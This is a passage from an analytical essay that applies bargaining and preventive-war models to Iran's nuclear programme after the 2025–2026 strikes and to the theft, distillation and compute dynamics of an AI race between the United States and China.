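Iraq in 2003 fits the prediction only slightly better. The earliest date in the American estimate, 2007, was about four years away, which is just inside Bas and Coe's definition. The programme did not exist, but that does not count against the prediction, which concerns what A believes.

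### What the strikes did to inspections

The United States joined the Israeli campaign on 22 June 2025 with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the main enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the enrichment plants that the campaign hit as destroyed or badly damaged.

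The bombing also left outsiders able to see much less of the programme. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attack began that day. According to Reuters, by November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they also could not establish the size or location of the uranium stockpile.

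Bas and Coe's two-stage model shows how this could raise the risk of another war. Suppose an attack sends B back to the first stage, where it has a 10% chance per period of reaching the second, as in the slowest programme considered earlier. The table compares the case where A sometimes learns B's stage with the case where A learns nothing until B has the weapon.

| | A has a 30% chance per period of learning B's stage | A learns nothing |
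|---|---|---|
| Periods without news before A attacks | 6 | 3 |
| B gets the weapon | 44% | 14% |
| Mistaken war (B is still in the first stage) | 20% | 73% |

A stops waiting sooner because it no longer expects reassuring news. An attack that delays the programme but drives out the inspectors can therefore lead to another attack based on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro's model leaves this out because its attacks stop B from arming for a time without making B harder to watch afterwards.

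The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the new war also damaged nuclear facilities. Missing information about uranium probably does not explain the whole decision, however. According to Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026), the first strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior figures, which suggests that the attackers had wider aims.

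In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement to end the war. Under the draft American officials read to journalists, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports. A temporary waiver lets the United States punish cheating, an ability that a deal requires in Coe's model. But it also gives Iran reason to fear that compliance will bring no lasting relief, the outcome Pauly describes in Iraq. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran's promise not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

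The inspectors did not get that access. In late October, International Business Times reported that the agency had referred Iran's file to the Security Council (*UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the preceding quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. It may be hiding something, but a state that wanted to conceal only the location of its remaining equipment would also refuse inspections if it expected them to reveal targets for further bombing. Coe and Vaynman describe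 the same conflict between openness and safety.

By early December Iran and the United States were not close to a nuclear settlement. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not authorised nuclear talks, according to Naharnet. In late October Trump had said that the United States still had to "take care" of Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site in central Iran. Iran denies that it is a nuclear site, and inspectors have not been able to check.

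## What a stolen AI model changes in these models

A state that steals a bomb design still has to make the fissile material, which takes large plants and years of work. An advanced AI system is also expensive to develop, but the finished product is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the file can run the system if they have enough computing power. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Sella Nevo and colleagues, who wrote that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

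The bargaining models apply to any weapon that changes who would win a war, so they can cover a stolen AI model with different parameters. In the table, A is the state whose companies built the model and B is the rival that may copy it.

| Parameter | Nuclear programme | Copied AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rate (λ) | Rises as B's work advances | Depends on A's security, so it may be high even if B's own work is going badly |
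| Speed of the shift | B gets the weapon after years of work | B may draw level in one step |
| Observability | Plants and tests are hard to hide | A still has the original and may notice nothing |
| Size of the shift | Large even with a few bombs | Depends on how much computing power B has |
| Durability | Decades | Perhaps months, until A has a better model |

### How likely a copy is

In Bas and Coe's two-stage model, A worries less when it learns that B's programme is still in the first stage. That news is less reassuring if B can skip both stages by copying A's model. Theft also adds to B's chance of succeeding through its own research. If B has a 3% chance per period of developing an equivalent model and a separate 5% chance of stealing one, its total chance is almost 8%. Either risk alone is below the 6.6% at which A attacks in the earlier example, but together they exceed it.

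There is too little public evidence to quantify the risk of theft. The best-documented case involves trade secrets rather than model weights. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information to benefit two Chinese companies. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In August the judge upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out those for economic espionage, because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October.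 Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The formal models treat B as a single actor, but the judge's ruling suggests that a company that steals an AI model may not share it with its government. A may therefore know about a theft without knowing whether it has changed the balance of power.

Accusations of copying a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, are much more common. Distillation is a normal research technique, but American developers forbid competitors to use it on their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"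 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The most serious allegation is in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six firms and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The three American agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and say it made development significantly faster and cheaper. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

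The American companies compete with the firms they accuse, so they have an interest in attributing those firms' progress to copying. The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, but it is still unclear how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from the firms' own engineering.

Distillation also differs from theft in the formal models. B trains its own model to imitate A's instead of getting A's weights, and it can imitate only models it can already query. This is more like a steady decline in A's lead than a sudden shift. As in the earlier six-step decline, B may be able to prevent an attack by making concessions along the way, unless A cares a great deal about its eventual position.

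A sudden shift would require B to take the weights themselves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. This shows that players found theft an obvious move, but not how often a real attempt would succeed. None of the cases above is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, but that is only slightly reassuring, because a successful theft might go unnoticed or the victim might keep quiet.

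### When the victim does not know

In Bas and Coe's models, A learns at once when B gets the weapon. A company may not notice that someone has copied its model's weights, because it still has them and the model works as before. Discovery can also take a long time. Prosecutors say that Ding began stealing from Google around mid-2022, but they did not charge him until March 2024.

If B has a 5% chance per period of copying the model and A would never notice, there is a 40% chance that B has a copy after ten periods. In the earlier example, A would win a war with probability 0.8 if B had no copy and 0.5 if it did. A's real chance of winning after ten periods is therefore 0.68 on average.

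In Debs and Monteiro's game, suspicion gives A a reason to attack because B's weapon is not yet ready. But B can arm quickly by copying a file, so by the time A suspects a theft, the shift in power has probably already happened. An attack would then start a war at worse odds for A without preventing that shift.

A secret copy can also cause a war without a preventive motive. Suppose B has copied the model and A does not know. With war costs of 0.05 each, A thinks it can get 0.75 of the stake by fighting and will not settle for less. B knows that the odds are now even and will concede at most 0.55. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and B could solve it by proving that it has the model. But A would then look for the leak and close it, which might stop B from copying the next model. B may therefore prefer to keep the copy secret, even though a secret copy wins it no concessions.

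A may also make the opposite mistake and blame theft for a sudden improvement in B's models that came from B's own research. AI developers have become much more secretive, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* warns that anyone relying on public information is likely to have a limited or flawed picture.

### What a copy is worth without the chips

Two states with the same model weights can still be unequal, because the one with more computer chips can run more copies of the model or run them for longer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this will matter more as AI improves, because extra computing power will then act like extra researchers, workers and, if necessary, soldiers. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*,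 puts it at about seven to one.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that the chips at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia match about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That probably makes the site one of China's largest AI data centres, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

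China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. A major reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

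But Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site. Rented chips would be unreliable in a conflict, though, because the countries that host them could cut off access. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), the American government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to block China's access to rented chips, smuggled chips and model outputs at the same time.

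The formula for λ*, the risk above which A attacks, shows roughly how much B's computing power could matter. Suppose half of the earlier shift of 0.3 happens as soon as B can run the stolen model at all, because some military uses need only a few copies. The other half depends on how B's computing power compares with A's. War costs are again 0.05 for each side, and δ is 0.95.

| B's computing power relative to A's | Shift in A's chance of winning | Risk of theft per period at which A attacks |
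|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.30 | 6.6% |
| One third | 0.20 | 13% |
| One ninth | 0.17 | 20% |
| Just enough to run the model | 0.15 | 26% |

Halving the shift quadruples the risk of theft that A will tolerate. If the shift were only 0.10, it would be no larger than the total cost of war, and A would never attack, however likely a theft was.

The split into equal halves is arbitrary, and nobody has measured how much any AI model would change the odds of a war. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a claim that China already uses copied capabilities in military AI. If that is true, copying has some military value, but the claim does not show how much.

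Chips also give A another chance to act after a theft. B can copy a file in secret, but it needs buildings, electricity and imported parts to run the model on a large scale, and satellites can detect some of this. A can then limit the second half of the shift with export controls, which resemble the low-level operations in Schram's model. If A bombed B, it would also have to target the chips, because B could keep further copies of the weights elsewhere.

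### How long a copy stays useful

A stolen AI model becomes less valuable once A has a better one, which may be soon, whereas a bomb built decades ago still deters attack. Wang estimates that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the follower starts six months behind the leader.

That model measures a lead in two ways, by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and by how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The second measure depends on how fast the leader's advances spread. If B steals A's latest model, both measures fall to about zero, but A regains a lead as soon as it has something better. If the theft saves B only six to nine months, the shift in power is small unless AI is advancing so fast that a few months could decide a war.

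B also gains less by stealing a secret model as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, get better. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States.

A short-lived gain is not always safer, though. Suppose B has copied the model, so a war would be fought at even odds, but A's next model will return A's chance of winning to 0.8. B now expects to lose ground, and by the same formula it attacks if the chance of this shift is above about 14% per period. Bas and Coe's analysis of a state that gains an advantage and then fears losing it also applies here. B has less reason to attack now if it expects to copy the next model as well.

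This danger depends on whether B can win before the copy is out of date. B may be able to do that in a fast campaign of cyberattacks, but probably not in a long war with armies and factories. If the copy kept B level with A for only half of a war, the effective shift might be nearer 0.15 than 0.3, and A would again tolerate a 26% risk of theft.

The effect of a theft also depends on what B steals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats model weights and research ideas as the two main secrets to protect. Weights give B one model, whereas research ideas can help B train later ones, so the effect of stolen ideas may last longer, although it takes more time to appear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still take away a substantial part of a leader's lead. The secrets that Ding took are closer to research ideas than to weights.

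Stolen weights would have a lasting effect if the model could do AI research. B could then use the copy to develop better models instead of falling behind again. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) retells the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a leak of one model's weights to a foreign power starts a rush to copy the system and scale it up. Even with such a model, B's supply of chips would limit how fast the copies could work.

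### Why better security may calm one side and alarm the other

So far A has been the leader in AI, worried that B will catch up. But the laggard may also have a reason to attack, because the leader may soon pull so far ahead that the laggard could never resist its demands. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a game in which the laggard decides whether to start a preventive conflict before the leader gains a "decisive strategic advantage". The leader tries to avoid the conflict by signalling that it would not use such an advantage against the laggard's sovereignty.

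Copying the leader's model makes the leader's advantage less secure, which gives the leader a reason to attack. But a laggard that expects to copy it has less to fear from falling behind. Unlike a promise of restraint, this protection does not depend on trusting the leader.

The next table illustrates this by extending Bas and Coe's formula, which they did not apply to AI. The two states start with equal chances of winning a war. If the leader pulls ahead, the laggard's chance falls to 0.2. It returns to 0.5 if the laggard then copies the leader's model. War costs and δ are as before. Once ahead, the leader takes as much as the laggard will accept. For simplicity, the laggard can never get ahead first.

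| Laggard's chance per period of copying the model | What the leader does once it is ahead | Laggard attacks beforehand if the leader's chance per period of pulling ahead is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Keeps the peace | 9.6% |
| 4% | Keeps the peace | 11.3% |
| 6% | Keeps the peace | 13.8% |
| 7% | Attacks | 9.6% |

If better security cuts the chance of copying from 7% to 6%, both sides become less likely to attack, because the leader no longer has a reason to strike and the laggard no longer has to fear that it will. But if security improves further, from 6% to 2%, the laggard becomes more willing to attack, while the leader still has no reason to. If the leader's chance of pulling ahead is 12% per period, for example, the laggard attacks at 2% but not at 6%.

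China's shortage of chips probably strengthens the laggard's motive relative to the leader's. With fewer chips in China, the leader loses less from a theft, but copying also protects the laggard less. If copying raised the laggard's chance of winning only from 0.2 to 0.35, a 6% chance of copying would raise its threshold for attack to 10% instead of 13.8%.

These are inferences from the models, and there is no direct evidence that any government reasons this way, but they bear on current proposals for AI security. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it implausible to secure AI companies against the most capable states and recommends protecting them against terrorists and insiders instead. That would reduce the danger from smaller groups while leaving a rival great power some prospect of catching up. By contrast, the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues,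 2026) gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. If such a strategy stopped nearly all theft, the leader would have less reason to attack, but a laggard that had counted on copying would have more reason to.

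## Would states attack to stop a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival that seeks sole control of superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Each state would hold back because it knew that others could wreck its project. In the models, the laggard corresponds to state A, which fears the shift in power, and the leader to state B.

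The prediction requires a shift large enough to be worth stopping and a cheap way to stop it. Critics have disputed both.

### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose 1995 article posed the puzzle of why states fight, doubts that the shift in power would be large. He says so in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.

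To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test them together beforehand, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could make the problem harder by using decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, the target could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or launch them from underwater vehicles near its ports.

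Economic growth would not give the state leading in AI much military leverage. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker.

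He concedes that AI could help a state take territory that is less vital, for instance by improving China's ability to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. AI might greatly shift the balance of power over such territory. But a war between nuclear powers would do very great damage relative to the value of anything short of survival.

If Fearon is right, preventive war makes little sense, but leaders may not share his view. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are correct. Bas and Coe's formula shows roughly how strong those expectations must be to prompt an attack. Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war today. If B's AI turns out to be decisive, A's chance falls to zero; otherwise it stays the same. The discount factor δ is 0.95, as before. The table shows how likely B's breakthrough must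 be in each period before A attacks.

| A's belief that the AI would be decisive | War costs each side 0.05 | War costs each side 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 19% | A never attacks |
| 30% | 58% | A never attacks |
| 20% | A never attacks | A never attacks |

Fearon's argument can therefore prevent a war even if leaders only half believe it. Nuclear weapons also deter A by raising the cost of war. Even if A is sure that B's AI will be decisive later, it would have to fight a nuclear-armed B now, at a cost probably far above the values in the table.

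Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Such a preemptive attack could happen even if Fearon is right about the long-term balance. They also warn that secret cyberattacks could leave one side unaware that its forces no longer work, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Fearon draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology, arguing that if neither side can be sure its own systems are free of intruders, both should be more reluctant to start anything complicated.

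### Whether sabotage is cheap enough

Fearon's argument that states would not attack is strongest for war, but Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage, which they stress would be easy. Bas and Coe argued that limited attacks follow the same logic as wars. If so, a shift in power too small to justify a war may still justify sabotage.

Suppose B has a chance λ per year of getting the AI, and A would lose D per year from then on. If A can stop the project for one year, the delay is worth

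δλD/[1 − δ(1 − λ)].

With λ at 10% and δ at 0.95, this is about 0.66 × D. Suppose sabotage does A no harm unless it starts a war. The next table shows roughly how large a risk of war A would accept in return for the delay, with losses from war measured in units of one year's whole stake.

| A's yearly loss once B has the AI (D) | Value of a year's delay | Acceptable risk if war would cost A 1 | Acceptable risk if war would cost A 10 |
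|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% | 3.3% |

In the first row, the shift is no larger than the basic example's combined cost of war, so A would never start a war over it. A would still sabotage the project if it could keep the risk of escalation low enough. Fearon's argument therefore implies that sabotage is less valuable, but doesn't rule it out.

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* also requires the threat of sabotage to be strong enough to deter. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious point at which to attack. In the example, if an operation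 delayed B by a month instead of a year, all the figures in the table would be about one-twelfth as large.

These objections weaken the case for deterrence more than they weaken the prediction that sabotage will happen. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI targets require few resources, so a state has little reason to refrain from trying them even if they will probably fail. A victim may also be unable to prove who was responsible, which weakens any threat to retaliate. The most likely result is probably a lot of low-level interference that slows projects slightly without deterring anyone from continuing them.

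States can also physically attack data centres. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so the bombing, like most attacks on nuclear facilities, is weak evidence of what a state at peace would do.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less, and prepare to counter whatever military uses of AI rivals develop. They do not intend this strategy to win the AI race or slow it down.

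In Schram's work, low-level operations can avert a full war. If B's defences stopped such operations, A might have to choose between war and accepting the shift in power. This is a serious concern only if A would be willing to fight, and a nuclear power probably would not be willing to fight another. Resilience is therefore likely to make attacks less common between the United States and China, though not necessarily between states without nuclear weapons.

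### When leaders would find an attack worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess the likelihood of an attack most directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

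Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes. They correspond fairly well to parts of the models.

| Variable | Counterpart in the models |
|---|---|
| Character of the expected shift in power | The fall in A's chance of winning, and how soon it is likely |
| Effectiveness of preventive action | How long an attack stops B |
| Cost of preventive action | A's cost of war, or of sabotage |
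| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Whether A expects any benefit from peace after the shift |

The last variable, inevitability, is similar to the surplus term in Bas and Coe's model, which shrinks if A expects to fight B after the shift anyway. Burdette and Demelash define inevitability more broadly, to include a rival that would make excessive demands without going to war.

They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Leaders would also have to believe that an attack would work without escalating into a general war. It is hard to meet all these conditions at once, which makes the low overall estimate plausible. The chance that a rival could copy the model also makes a lasting lead less likely.

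Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The models support this if AGI improves a state's chances in war. In the basic example, a leader whose chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 attacks if the risk of that fall is above 6.6% per period. A laggard facing an equally large fall, from 0.5 to 0.2, attacks only if the risk is above 14.5%. The leader's threshold is lower because it has more to gain from fighting now and less to gain from another period of peace.

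This result holds only if the leader can use its advantage. If Fearon is right, a monopoly on AGI would not give a state an 80% chance of winning anything important from a nuclear-armed rival, and the leader would have no better reason to attack than the laggard does.

In role-playing exercises reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is a little evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage has the expected effect on policy. But participants chose their own beliefs, so those who already favoured tough policies may also have been readier to believe in such an advantage.

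Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed seems irresponsible. The first table supports the worry about telling them, since a stronger belief that AI will be decisive lowers the threshold for attack. But leaders who first learn how powerful AI may become during a crisis would have less time to find an alternative to force.

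### Whether a fast and visible advance is safer

Sarah Kreps, who compiled the record of attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues in the same collection as Fearon that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got. A quick advance toward AGI would shorten this period. She assumes governments could follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training and the computing power in use, even if the models stayed secret. AGI could then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction, so fewer crises would escalate by mistake.

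Her argument combines speed and visibility, which have separate effects in the models. Suppose uncertainty creates a 2% risk each year, until AGI arrives, that an accidental crisis leads to war. The total risk is about 10% over a five-year race and 33% over a twenty-year race. But the leader's chance of breaking through is roughly 20% per year in the five-year race, compared with about 5% in the twenty-year race. The laggard in the last example attacks when that yearly chance is above 14.5%, so it would attack in the five-year race but not in the twenty-year one.

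If war costs each side 0.12 instead of 0.05, the laggard's threshold rises to 54%. The laggard then tolerates both races, and the fast one is safer because it leaves less time for mistakes. Kreps's advice is therefore sound if Fearon is right that war would be too costly to be worthwhile, but dangerous if the laggard is close to attacking.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, greater visibility into B's program can deter B from arming, but only if A's threat to attack is credible. In Bas and Coe's two-stage model, it can make war more likely, because A more often finds out that B is close to getting the weapon. Better forecasts would mainly help prevent wars caused by private information, and would not remove the commitment problem.

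Kreps admits that transparency is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She also expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their work, and that competition already leads them to cut corners on safety and security, so a faster race would make theft easier.

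Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control could make AI visible enough. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets, the problem Vaynman and Coe described. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

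This might allow verification without exposing everything else, much as the sensor at a Soviet factory gate did under the 1987 missile treaty. But it would not address a lagging state's fear of AI that speeds up a rival's research and whole economy, because that AI would count as civilian.

### Whether a leader could promise restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" a rival, their term for using a decisive advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

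The promise does not have to be perfect, because a rival may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one this way. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be decisive if the United States succeeds, and an 80% chance that the United States would then trample it. The combined chance is 48%, and with war costs of 0.05 for each side, China attacks if an American breakthrough is more than about 21% likely per period. If the promise halves the second probability to 40%, the combined chance falls to 24% and China never attacks.

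In that example, American intentions are the only problem. But in Fearon's original model, a promise not to trample A would give it less to fear but would still leave it with a worse settlement.

Patell and Guest distinguish two ways for the United States to make a promise credible. Costly signals either penalize it for breaking the promise or show that it is willing to give something up to reassure others. Foreclosure guarantees make it difficult or impossible for the United States to break the promise, even if it later wants to.

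The simplest costly signal is a public commitment, which constrains the government because breaking it would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest identify two problems that advanced AI makes worse, and they call the first the power shift problem. The penalty has to outweigh what the leader could gain after it has become much stronger, and a sum that looks large now may be trivial after rapid economic growth. Suppose trampling would permanently raise the leader's share of the stake from 0.5 to 1. With δ = 0.95, that gain is worth 10 times the whole stake for one year, so only a larger penalty would deter an aggressive leader. Reputational damage is unlikely to be that large. Voters may not mind if their government breaks a promise to an adversary, and other states may no longer be able to punish it.

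The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that the people who make a promise may change their minds or lose office. Signalling models usually assume that a state's underlying preferences, its "type", stay fixed. The paper's formal appendix examines the main kinds of costly signal and shows that a signal can be credible under this assumption but fail if the type can change.

Suppose a rival concludes from a signal that the present American government is 90% likely to be restrained, but each year there is a 10% chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive and stays that way. After five years, the rival should put the probability of restraint at only 53%. The rival may expect faster change if it thinks overwhelming power would itself corrupt American leaders.

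Spending money to show good intentions, without changing future incentives, is probably the weakest approach. An aggressive leading state could spend the money, wait until it has the advantage and then use it. Measures that change what the leading state can do later are more promising but harder to carry out. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI systems, hardware that prevents some capabilities, and changes to the rules on war powers. Their more speculative options depend partly on technology that does not yet exist.

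They conclude that the United States would struggle to demonstrate restraint to a rival that was certain the United States alone would get powerful new capabilities, though a combination of policy changes and technical breakthroughs might work. Demonstrating restraint is more feasible if the rival is uncertain about this, as it realistically would be. It is also easier if the rival expects the American advantage to be temporary, because a promise of restraint then only has to last until the rival catches up. The prospect of the rival copying an American model could therefore make an American promise more useful, unless the United States could overpower the rival first.

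The United States has given up some military advantage for stability before. Patell and Guest note that at times during the Cold War it designed its nuclear forces for strategic stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war. A promise about AI would also have to cover private companies, at least in the eyes of other governments. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

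### Games about the AI race itself

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games that begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. The payoffs below, chosen only for illustration, have this structure. Each number is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

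| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage pays 1 more whatever the rival does, so both countries choose it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and powerful new weapons that follow from AGI breakthroughs. Each makes competition more intense and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play may seem surprising, because countries in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma can punish each other for cheating. In the example, with δ = 0.95, the threat to stop cooperating forever is easily enough to sustain cooperation. But suppose successful sabotage has some chance of putting the saboteur permanently ahead, so that it keeps getting 4 and its rival can never punish it. Cooperation then fails if that chance is above about 65%.

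In Root's last extension, both countries also face growing shared risks, such as misuse, loss of control over AI or its spread to others. These risks can create conditions for cooperation to limit AI's spread. In the example, suppose every country that chooses sabotage adds a risk that lowers each country's payoff by 1.5. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 2.5 instead of 4, so cooperating is better. Cooperating is also better against a rival that sabotages, yielding −1.5 compared with −2 for sabotage.

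The option of striking first can partly undo this. If a country that cooperates while its rival strikes loses a further 1, it gets −2.5, which is worse than the −2 from striking too. Mutual cooperation and mutual attack are then both stable. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore keep the peace, but only if each country thinks the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a narrower choice, in which two countries decide at the same time whether to speed up their AI development by spending less on safety. One country gets AGI first and receives the larger benefit, while the other gets a smaller benefit as the technology spreads. Both countries accelerate if being first is worth more than the added risk. If the added risk outweighs the value of being first, they may still accelerate,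 but an agreement to slow down is more stable.

Neither country can attack or steal in the basic game, but with its payoffs, the possibility of theft would probably weaken the incentive to accelerate. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. Accelerating is then worth 1.2, before counting the added risk. If the second country could copy the winner's model, and this raised the value of coming second to 8, accelerating would be worth only 0.4. A country that counted the added risk as a loss of 1 would accelerate in the first case but not in the second.

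Few formal models seem to combine leakage with preventive attack. The prospect of copying reassures the laggard before a breakthrough but threatens the leader after one. A model that covered only the race would therefore understate the danger of leakage, and one that began after the leader's breakthrough would overstate it.
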